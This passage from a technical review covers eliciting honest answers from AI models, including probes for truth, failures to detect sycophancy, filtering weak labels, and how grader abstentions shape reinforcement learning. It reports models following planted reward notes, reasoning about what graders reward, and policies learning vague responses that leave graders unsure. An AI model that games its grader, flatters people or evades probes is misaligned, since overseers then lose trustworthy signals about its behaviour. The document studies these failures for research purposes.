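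The argument relies mainly on the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent between policies. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two policies if, for all the developers know, it could output either. With that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately once the simulator is known to earn full reward. The abstract does not mention indifference and states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the policy's behaviour. But ordinary training uses only the policy's behaviour and can still favour policies that are easier for the algorithm to reach, a preference called an inductive bias.

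The theorem therefore shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. It would hold even if this happened in one run out of a million, or if it never happened but developers had no way of knowing that. To conclude that a model is honest, a developer needs evidence about inductive biases as well as correct rewards.

### Which policy is easier to learn?

Christiano and colleagues looked for reasons why training might produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. One is that a penalty on complexity might favour translation, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's internal state. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translation gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person. If the predictor tracks atoms,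 even answering "how many people are in the room?" could require a complicated translation.

Speed might also favor the translator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. This advantage disappears if the training questions require little human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less damaging than the others, because a well-chosen set of difficult training questions might restore the advantage.

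They did not accept either idea as a solution because they rejected any proposal once they could imagine one plausible case in which it failed. They still thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalize honestly. Their counterexamples, like the theorem, do not show how often training would go wrong.

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, November 2026) shows how strongly training can favour the wrong rule when two rules fit every label. Jia and Wu fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In the training questions, the note "(Reward: 5)" stood beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside each wrong one. Every training answer was correct, so a model could match all the labels either by answering the question or by following the note.

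In the test, the researchers moved the high-valued note to a wrong option. The models chose that option on 97–100% of questions, compared with 12–16% for models that had trained without notes. With the notes removed, the same models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average. They had kept the skill but stopped using it when the note was present, so a test without notes would not have revealed the problem. Notes with the invented word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had the same effect. Two of the models were told to ignore the notes, but they still followed the misplaced note on 97% and 100% of questions.

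The effect shrank when the training notes were less reliable. On a set of science questions, one model followed a note that marked the wrong option 94.6% of the time if the notes had always been right in training, and 5.3% of the time if they had been right only half the time. The training answers were correct in both cases, but the unreliable notes gave the model many examples where following the note led to the wrong answer. For a human simulator, the equivalent examples would be problems that the grader misjudges but someone else labels correctly, and these are removed when training is restricted to the region where the grader is reliable.

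A note beside an answer is much easier to detect than a person's opinion, which a model has to infer. Jia and Wu suggest that models may prefer the note because it is the simpler rule, but they did not measure simplicity. They also used imitation and preference training, not reinforcement learning with a live grader. The experiment refutes the idea that correct labels lead to the intended rule by default, but it doesn't show that models tend to become human simulators.

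There is some evidence that models reason about their graders during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) cites earlier findings that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, with no special prompting. A model can do this and still answer truthfully when the grader is wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test. But it is harder to dismiss simulating the grader as too complicated for a model to learn when models already reason this way.

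### Reading the truth from a model that gives wrong answers

Another way to study inductive bias is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Like the reporter in the vault, it might learn to detect the truth or merely to predict what the model will output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for which the two differ. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes/no questions, which gave 96 models. When the prompt contained the name "Alice", training rewarded the true answer. When it contained "Bob", training rewarded the answer given by a mistaken rule. In the addition questions, for example, a sum counted as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit was one too high, so 23 + 41 = 74 counted as correct and 64 did not.

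The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name, where the model's answers matched the truth. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, using prompts with Bob's name, where the model's answers followed the mistaken rule. A developer would be in the same situation if the only trusted examples were easy ones and the model had become untruthful on hard ones.

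They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average against the truth, and a probe trained with the true answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best easy-trained probe scored 0.79, so it recovered

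(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, which the paper gives as 75% from unrounded figures. When the probe did not also have to cross from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%. Untruthful answers alone therefore cost 11 percentage points of recovery, and harder questions cost another 14.

Results varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about film or product sentiment and about which hemisphere a city is in, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. For two of the question sets, the percentages are almost meaningless because the gap was tiny. All the probes were linear, meaning each computes a weighted sum of the activations.

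Results also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some on later layers predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached at least 95% of its best above-chance performance on the kind of data it was trained on. Applying this rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, but they chose it partly because their own results and earlier work showed that middle layers transferred better. A developer who used the final layer might get a probe that passed every check on trusted examples and then repeated the model's false answers.

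The team also tried to detect untruthful answers without finding the true ones. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method needs no examples of untruthful answers, but someone still has to decide how unusual a pattern must be to be flagged, and truthful answers to hard questions may also be flagged.

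These results are the best evidence in this group that learning from easy, trusted cases can favour truth over imitation. But the conditions were favourable. Training had taught each model the true answers in Alice's contexts, so the truth was probably well represented in its activations. Bob's mistakes followed short rules, unlike most human errors. The probes also left the models unchanged. If developers used a probe's output as the reward, the probe would become another grader, and the model could learn to produce activations that the probe scores highly.

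Later work describes cases where such probes fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only to cases where the truth and the answer prescribed for the model are the same. Such a probe could be tracking either one, and more tests on the same kind of case can't show which. A probe fitted to a wider mix of cases recovered the truth perfectly in the final layer of the paper's main model, but this required a larger set that included labelled examples where the two differ. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transfer much less well when judging a statement takes even a few more computational steps, so the easy-to-hard transfer in the quirky models may not extend to problems that need long calculations.

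The most relevant failure for a model that aims to please its grader is that probes can miss sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Training on every type together fixed this, so the activations did contain a usable signal. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was also better in base models than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, so probes trained on simple facts may not catch it.

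### When another feature is more noticeable than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when the data contain what they call a salient feature, one that the model represents more strongly than truth. Their easy-to-hard method trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on other tasks. They compared it with methods that use no correct labels, such as probes that look for consistent differences between a statement and its opposite.

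In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the better of two solutions to a grade-school math problem, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt in which a professor endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random. The endorsement carried no information about which was correct, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when the researchers added extra punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its verb tense.

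The professor's opinion is close to what an evaluation simulator would track. The experiment shows that a method trained on clean labels about numbers can lose accuracy when an authority's opinion competes with the truth. It does not show that the probe had learned to predict the professor's opinion in general, because a 10-point drop leaves most answers unaffected.

The effect was stronger with political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions agreed better with whether it was left-wing or right-wing than with whether it was correct, except for methods that combined many probes derived from the main patterns in the activations. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method predicted political leaning. In comments from a news site, toxicity had a similar advantage over sexual explicitness, and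 all but one of the methods predicted toxicity at least as well as the requested feature.

The team then asked whether the methods could recognise questions that have no correct answer. They mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgements, using Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions, high for right ones and low for wrong ones, and middling scores to the value judgements. They measured this by relative confidence:

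relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the math scores) / (variance of all scores, with both sets weighted equally)

Suppose both sets of scores have the same mean. If the math scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, the combined variance is 2.5 and the relative confidence is 2 / 2.5 = 80%. If the variances are equal, it is 50%. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%, although some ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

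A developer could not use scores like these to find the questions on which a model's answer should not count. However, a low value does not always mean that the method was equally confident about the political statements and the math solutions. The measure also falls when a method scores all of one set higher than the other, as some methods did.

Easy training clearly succeeded in one test, which used sequences of computer commands, some harmless and some designed to install malware. The number-comparison probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Methods that learned from the unlabelled commands did not exceed 0.75 when at least 99% of their training sequences were harmless. This imbalance did not affect the easy-trained probe because it never trained on those sequences. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the probe's AUROC was only 0.67.

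Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, or combining many probes, helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the problems. A developer might do better with training tasks closer to the target, since comparing numbers is very different from judging political claims or malware. The study also did not test fine-tuning. But the method failed in the tests with the professor and the political statements even though every easy label was correct, so accurate grading alone was not enough to make the method follow the truth.

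### Telling the model how good its oversight is

If a model will learn about its grader anyway, developers could describe the grader openly. Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) added a description of the grader to every training prompt. After training, they replaced it with a description of a better grader than any used in training. The hope is that the model learns how its answers should change with the quality of oversight and extends that pattern to the better grader.

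Their first experiment used political writing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 examples from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with no neutral examples. One version of the model was trained with a label naming each example's perspective, a second with no labels, and a third with the labels in random order. They then tested the model on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, using a prompt that described an unbiased evaluator, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the model treated both sides alike.

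| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% |

The correct labels raised the even-handedness score by 15 points, and the result with shuffled labels shows that extra text in the prompt was not the cause. Still, the original model was much more even-handed than any of the fine-tuned ones. Biased training lowered the score by 32 points, and the correct labels recovered a little under half of that loss. The original model refused more often, on 8.7% of requests compared with 0.5% for the model with correct labels. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training examples, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of the improvement as uncertain.

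The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily flattery would sway the grader. The label gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so it ranged from 33% to 100%. At test time the label was 0%, which never appeared in training.

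Models trained with correct labels accepted wrong answers at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Accuracy rose to 73.8%, from 51.5% without labels. The reported error rates and accuracies add up to nearly 100%, so the rates appear to be shares of all problems, about half of which had wrong answers. If so, the models without labels accepted almost every wrong answer, and those with correct labels accepted somewhat under half. These are averages over nine runs. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

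The reward formula makes this test less demanding. When s is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it, so about half of the training prompts rewarded the honest response. A model with correct labels could learn to be honest when the percentage is low and apply the same rule at 0%. A model without labels could not tell the prompts apart. Since s averages 1, it earned the same average reward for accepting wrong answers as for rejecting them, so it had no incentive to change its original behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can use labels to separate good feedback from bad when training contains both. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the grader never rewards the honest answer on the cases that matter.

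Like Sun and colleagues, the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by testing it on problems with known answers. A developer would not have such answers for tasks that nobody can check. The researchers ran the test every 50 steps, at a suggestibility level outside the training range.

Evaluation-conditioned training encourages the policy to adapt to whichever grader the prompt describes, and then describes a better one. It does not try to prevent what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. This resembles the dependence on visible notes that Jia and Wu warn about, but uses it for a good purpose. Whether it leads to true answers depends on how the policy interprets the description of a grader it has never encountered. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore an implausible description and keep answering for the grader it knows from training. They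 expect models to give such descriptions at least some weight, but call the question uncertain.

They also concede that the descriptions may be inaccurate, but reply that developers will find it easier to describe how their feedback goes wrong than to provide feedback that never does. This is persuasive for a known fault, such as a weakness for flattery. It is less persuasive when an engineer does not realise that he is missing a class of bugs, because nobody would know to include that in the description.

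## Can a weak grader tell which of its own labels to trust?

A developer who cannot describe a grader's faults may still be able to identify its doubtful labels and leave them out of training. In the studies below, the grader is a weak model that writes one label for each question. The policy, usually called the student, is a stronger model that trains on those labels.

The theory behind this kind of filtering is called selective classification. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One gives a label h(x) for each question x, and the other gives a confidence score g(x). The classifier outputs h(x) if g(x) is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise outputs nothing.

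Suppose a weak model labels ten questions, and a developer sorts the labels from the highest score to the lowest. In that order they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Keeping the top three gives 30% coverage and 100% purity. Keeping the top six gives 60% coverage and 83% purity, and keeping everything gives 60% purity. A perfect ordering would have put all six right labels first. In general, if a share a of all labels is right, the best possible purity at coverage c is

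1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The wrong label in fourth place is a confident error. If the developer raises the threshold enough to exclude it, they also exclude the three correct labels below it.

When a filter keeps a fixed number of the grader's highest-scoring labels, only the order of the confidence scores matters. A correction that shrinks overconfident scores but keeps their order selects the same labels. Rabanser and Papernot find that this common kind of recalibration therefore does little to improve selection. A better filter needs new information about which labels are wrong.

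### Where to set the threshold

The classic answer is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives in a general form. Let a wrong label cost 1, a right label cost nothing and a discarded label cost c. If a label has probability p of being right, keeping it costs 1 − p on average. The developer should discard it when that is at least as much as c, which means when

p ≤ 1 − c

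With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If three labels have probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 of being correct, the rule keeps the first two and discards the third. The expected penalties are 0.05 and 0.15 for the labels it keeps and 0.20 for the one it discards. They total 0.40, compared with 0.60 for keeping all three.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the developer doesn't need the exact probabilities. At c = 0.2, the developer only has to know whether each probability is above 0.8. But even that can be hard to tell, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

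Another problem with using Chow's rule to select training data is that it weights all wrong labels equally and all discarded labels equally. Discarding a hard question may hurt the student more than discarding an easy one, and 50 wrong labels that follow a pattern may hurt it more than 50 that do not.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on the selection

A score is calibrated if, for example, labels with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Developers often check this only on average, which can hide errors that matter when choosing which labels to keep. Suppose 500 labels have a score of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while another 500 have a score of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. The average score and the overall accuracy are both 75%. But a developer who keeps only the labels scored above 0.8 would expect 90% of them to be right, when only 80% are.

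Calibration at every score would fix this example, but a score that is calibrated on the whole dataset can still be miscalibrated on part of it. Suppose 500 labels have a score of 0.9 and 90% of them are right. If 400 of them are about algebra and 98% of those are right, only 58% of the 100 about geometry are right. If someone selects the geometry questions, or uses the score on a pool with more geometry, the labels will be much less accurate than the score indicates. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, therefore define calibration on the accepted examples as a separate requirement. They train a second network to reject examples whose confidence scores look unreliable, even if the scores are high.

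They also note that a calibrated score can be useless. If 75% of labels are right and every label scores 0.75, calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate the right labels from the wrong ones.

With some trusted labels, a developer can measure where to set the confidence threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that compare two responses. The method accepts a cheap model's verdict only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger model. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of cases. The guarantee covers agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people also make.

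### Reading the weak model's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues get their confidence scores from a small neural network called a neural trust function. The weak model first responds to questions whose answers are known. For each response, the trust function takes the activations at the last token in the weak model's final layer as input and learns to predict whether the response is right. The researchers then apply it to the weak model's labels for new questions and train the student on the labels with the highest scores. Because the trust function is also trained on wrong responses, it cannot succeed just by predicting what the weak model will output, which was a risk for probes trained only on truthful answers.

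The experiments covered three areas. For world knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then scored labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions. For mathematics, it was trained on MATH and scored answers to the harder problems in Omni-MATH. The student models were then tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition. For chess, the trust function was trained on some Lichess puzzles and scored moves for other puzzles.

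When the smallest Qwen3 model supplied the labels, purity on world knowledge averaged 98%, ranging from 90.5% on questions about social situations (SocialIQA) to 100% on OpenBookQA. Purity was 95% in chess but only 69% on Omni-MATH.

The trust function's AUROC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The paper attributes the strong transfer mainly to MMLU's roughly 100,000 training questions. However, the large training set distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have learned from some of the questions it later scored, which would inflate the highest figures. SciQ and SocialIQA are probably fairer tests.

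The main measure of success is how much of the benefit of true labels the student recovers. It is calculated like the supervision gap recovered, with weak labels in place of easy examples and true labels in place of hard examples.

For example, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 73.8% on world knowledge before training, 80.9% after training on the trusted labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. It recovered 7.1 of a possible 7.4 points, or 96%. This table compares ways of choosing the labels for three of the students:

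| Labels chosen by | World knowledge, OLMo2-13B | World knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.2% | 86.8% | 72.5% |
| Weak model's probability for its answer | 17.6% | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| The same, with five solved examples in the prompt | 55.4% | 93.4% | – |
| Weak model's stated confidence | – | – | 65.0% |
| Agreement between two weak models | 39.2% | 75.0% | – |
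| Trust function | 95.9% | 101.3% | 92.5% |

The trust function did best for all three students. It beat unfiltered labels by 6.2 points of accuracy for the OLMo2 student, but by only 1.1 points for the Qwen3-14B student, because unfiltered labels already worked well there. For that student, choosing labels on which two weak models agreed was worse than not filtering. Two models can agree because they share a mistake, or because the question is too easy to teach the student much, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

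In chess, the Qwen3-14B student did better with the trusted labels (44.1%) than with true labels (39.9%). Many moves counted as wrong were good alternatives to the listed answer, so purity understates label quality in chess. But replacing those moves with the listed ones lowered the student's accuracy only to 43.6%, so most of the advantage must have come from the choice of puzzles. Easier puzzles explained much of it for the smallest student but none of it for the 14B student. The results were weaker with OLMo2, whose two larger students recovered only 76–78% in chess.

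### How many labels to keep

For world knowledge and mathematics, the researchers had every method keep the same number of labels, and they set that number using true answers, which a developer would lack. For world knowledge, it was the number of labels the weak model got right, up to 2,000, so a perfect ordering would have 100% purity at that point. For chess, they used a fixed 50,000 puzzles for every method.

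The paper also describes a way to choose the threshold from a small labelled sample of the new questions. If n sampled labels pass a threshold fixed in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In chess, the researchers used 3,000 labelled puzzles, set δ to 0.1 and aimed for an error rate of at most 10%. Their threshold kept about 470 of the sampled labels. That makes the margin about 4.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate could be at most about 5%. The same threshold kept 16% of the remaining puzzles, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong.

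The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the researchers considered 3,000 possible thresholds, so one could look safe by chance. A standard correction for this widens the margin at the chosen threshold to more than 10 points, and no threshold then meets the target. The paper suggests trying fewer thresholds or testing the chosen one on a separate sample.

The trust function failed when the format of the task changed. When trained on chess puzzles, it had an AUROC of 0.556 on multiple-choice answers, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.92 when trained on MMLU. Its average calibration error rose only from 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the failure.

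### Why labels that were 69% right worked so well

In mathematics, nearly a third of the labels the filter kept were wrong, yet the Qwen3 students trained on them recovered 89–93% of the benefit of true labels. Most of that recovery did not depend on the filter, since the same students recovered 73–85% with unfiltered labels. Filtering added 0.6 to 2.4 points of accuracy on AIME.

Qwen models may simply need little from their labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier work on spurious rewards, which found that these models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards say little about correctness. They therefore repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student and MATH problems labelled by a small Gemma model:

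| Labels for the Llama student | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% |
| Unfiltered labels | 43.0% |
| Trust function | 51.1% |
| True labels | 51.7% |

In this test, training helped with the filter and did harm without it, but 95% of the filtered labels were correct. Nobody trained the Llama student on labels that were 69% correct, so the only evidence that such labels are good enough comes from Qwen.

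The training method may also have limited the damage from wrong labels. The students were trained with GRPO, which rewarded a response if its final answer matched the stored label. When the label is wrong and none of the student's attempts match it, every attempt gets zero reward and the problem produces no update. So a wrong label does harm mainly when the student sometimes makes the same mistake. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it, and it would not apply to training that imitates the labels directly.

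The comparison with true labels was also easier than it sounds. The filter kept 416 labels from the smallest Qwen3 model, and the students trained on true labels got the same number of examples. A developer with true answers to all 2,749 problems in the pool could probably train better students.

Most of the 416 problems were easy. The two lowest difficulty levels supplied 83% of them but made up only 25% of the pool, so success on AIME depended on easy-to-hard generalization. The retained labels were also much less accurate on hard problems, where the student most needed correct ones. By the paper's figures, about 80% were right at the lowest level, compared with 10 out of 51 at the two highest.

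### Replacing doubtful labels

A filter that removes hard questions may leave the student with too little to learn from. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this on MATH. They had a weak model answer each question ten times and scored its confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Raising the confidence threshold made the labels more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Past a certain threshold, students trained on the more accurate labels did worse.

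In a second stage, the student trained on the confident labels answers each discarded question several times. The researchers add its consistent answers to the training set and retrain the original student on the enlarged set. On grade-school mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student scored 75.2% with unfiltered labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second. With a first-stage threshold of 60%, adding only the student's consistent answers raised its score from 80.1% to 81.5%, while adding all its answers lowered it to 78.8%.

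The paper reports this improvement as a rise from 7% to 121% in "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student with weak labels − weak model) / (student with true labels − weak model)

The gap here was only about 5.6 points, so modest gains produce a high PGR. PGR is also not comparable with the recovery figures above, because it starts from the weak model's accuracy instead of the student's own. The Qwen3-14B student that recovered 87% with unfiltered labels would have recovered 97% by this measure.

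In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) avoid using weak labels on questions the stronger model already knows how to answer. They use science questions with known answers to train the model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, with a small adjustment toward the labels of similar questions.

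With GPT-2 as the weak model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, this raised accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 83.3%, compared with 93.4% for true labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.6%, still far below the 89.9% for true labels.

This method can correct a confident error by the weak model, which no threshold on the weak model's own confidence can do. But a confident error by the student becomes its own training label. The prediction of what the student knows transferred well from ARC science questions to SciQ science questions, with an AUROC of 0.89. On grade-school mathematics the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The mathematics result gives no support for using the method on harder reasoning, although Lang and colleagues describe the results as showing some generalization across tasks and difficulties.

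Simple confidence filters have also had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the original labels were right but not when 70–80% were, even though the weak model's confidence was usually well calibrated. They had not tuned the method carefully, and filtering this strictly also discards most of the data.

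### The errors that remain

Purity measures how many labels in a training set are wrong, but not how easily a student can learn the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues found that a student largely overcomes random errors but copies errors that are easy to reproduce. To create reproducible errors, they trained linear classifiers on a model's activations on SciQ questions. Each weak classifier used only the first k numbers of every activation vector, while the student used all of them, so the student could copy a weak classifier exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The student agreed with the weak classifier's labels more often than those labels were right, a sign that it was copying their errors.

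The researchers also combined random and reproducible errors by adding random flips to the labels of a weak classifier that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the classifier had been before the flips, so it had learned to ignore the random errors but kept the reproducible ones.

Language models showed a similar contrast. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned them on label sets with the same error rate but different kinds of error, such as wrong labels on the longest questions or on those easiest for a strong model. Accuracy after training varied widely across these sets. The models learned the errors on the longest questions especially quickly, whereas with random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

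In the most extreme test, every prompt contained a sentence giving the weak label as someone's opinion. Copying the weak model then required no skill, and average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised PGR to about 80% on the original tasks, but to only 5% in this test.

A confidence filter is likely to change which kinds of errors remain, as well as how many. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Of these errors, 150 are scattered at random, and the other 50 are among 60 questions of one recognisable type, which the weak model labels confidently. A filter removes 140 of the scattered errors and 160 correct labels, but nothing from that type. The share of correct labels rises from 80% to 91%, but the 60 questions of that type now make up a larger share of the training set, and 50 of them are still labelled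 wrongly. The student can learn these remaining errors more easily than the scattered ones that the filter removed, which it could most easily have ignored.

It is not known whether real filters behave this way. Burns and colleagues did not filter the artificial label sets, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test whether students repeated the retained errors on new questions. When the labels came from real weak models, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller students did, which is some evidence against the worry. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human graders, because language models learn from human writing, which may make human errors much easier for them to imitate.

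A direct test would be to group the wrong labels that pass a filter by topic or type of mistake, then measure the student's accuracy on new questions from each group. If accuracy in those groups fell as overall purity rose, the filter would be concentrating harmful errors.

### Why fixed labels are an easier test

In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed the labels before the student trained on them. Shi and colleagues added new labels between rounds, but filtered and fixed them before training again. Lang and colleagues let the student's own answers replace some labels during training, but the weak model wrote its labels in advance and did not score the student's responses. Even in the mathematics experiments that used GRPO, a wrong label could reward only one wrong answer to one problem. The student had no way to find a new kind of bad response that the grader would accept.

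Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and they list the reward model's robustness to such training as an open problem. A trust function that scored the student's responses during training would face the same problem, as would a probe used as a reward. The developer would also have to decide what reward to give when the trust score was too low.

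## What happens inside reinforcement learning when the grader abstains?

A developer who filters fixed labels can leave out the doubtful ones. When a grader abstains during reinforcement learning, "no reward" can mean dropping the prompt, dropping the response, giving the response zero reward, or giving it less weight in training. These choices affect the policy differently, and some create an incentive for it to produce responses that make the grader abstain.

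### From rewards to updates

The simplest form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The usual form also divides by the standard deviation, and the result is called the advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

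Suppose the grader accepts two of four responses, rejects one and abstains on the last. If acceptance earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, both 0.5, gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the unscored response as strongly as the rejected one. If the algorithm drops the unscored response first, the remaining rewards of 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41.

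Two other designs are fairly common. The algorithm can count the abstention as a zero when it calculates the average but not train on that response. Or it can use a three-level scale, with 1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection and 0 for abstention.

| Treatment of the abstention | Each accepted response | Rejected response | Unscored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0, like a rejection | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
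| Dropped before averaging | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |
| Counted in the average only | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Scored 0, with rejections at −1 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

The three-level scale looks harmless in this group, but not on a harder problem. If the grader rejects three responses and abstains on the fourth, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The unscored response therefore gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58, so the policy learns to write more responses like the one the grader could not judge. The other three designs produce no update from these four responses.

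GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, so only the relative positions of the rewards matter. Rewards of 1 for acceptance, 0 for abstention and −1 for rejection therefore give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A developer who uses the first scale is giving abstentions half credit rather than a neutral reward.

Dropping the whole prompt avoids these effects within the group but can waste much of the data. If the grader abstains on a random 20% of responses, it scores all four responses in only 41% of groups of four, and all sixteen in only 3% of groups of sixteen. A milder rule drops a prompt only when its responses carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models, which samples another prompt whenever all the responses in a group get the same reward.

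Dropping individual correct responses because the grader abstains on them can strengthen the push toward a wrong response that it confidently accepts. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts one response, rejects two and abstains on a correct one. With the correct response dropped, the wrong one gets an advantage of +1.41. If the grader had accepted the correct response too, the wrong one would have got +1.

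### When doubt pays

Whether a policy gains by leaving the grader unsure depends on how well it would do otherwise. Suppose it can write a clear response, which the grader accepts with probability p, or a vague one, on which the grader always abstains. Acceptance earns 1, rejection costs λ and abstention earns 0. The clear response earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

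With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. On a problem where the grader accepts 30% of clear responses, a clear response earns −0.4 on average and a vague one earns 0. The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which may also be the ones where the grader is least certain.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests the same reward scale in a related setting, where the policy abstains by answering "I don't know". A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 70.1% of its attempts at grade-school math problems, so the break-even penalty was 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty 25% higher, the trained model abstained on 11% of the new problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it abstained even on problems it had always solved, where answering would have earned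 more reward.

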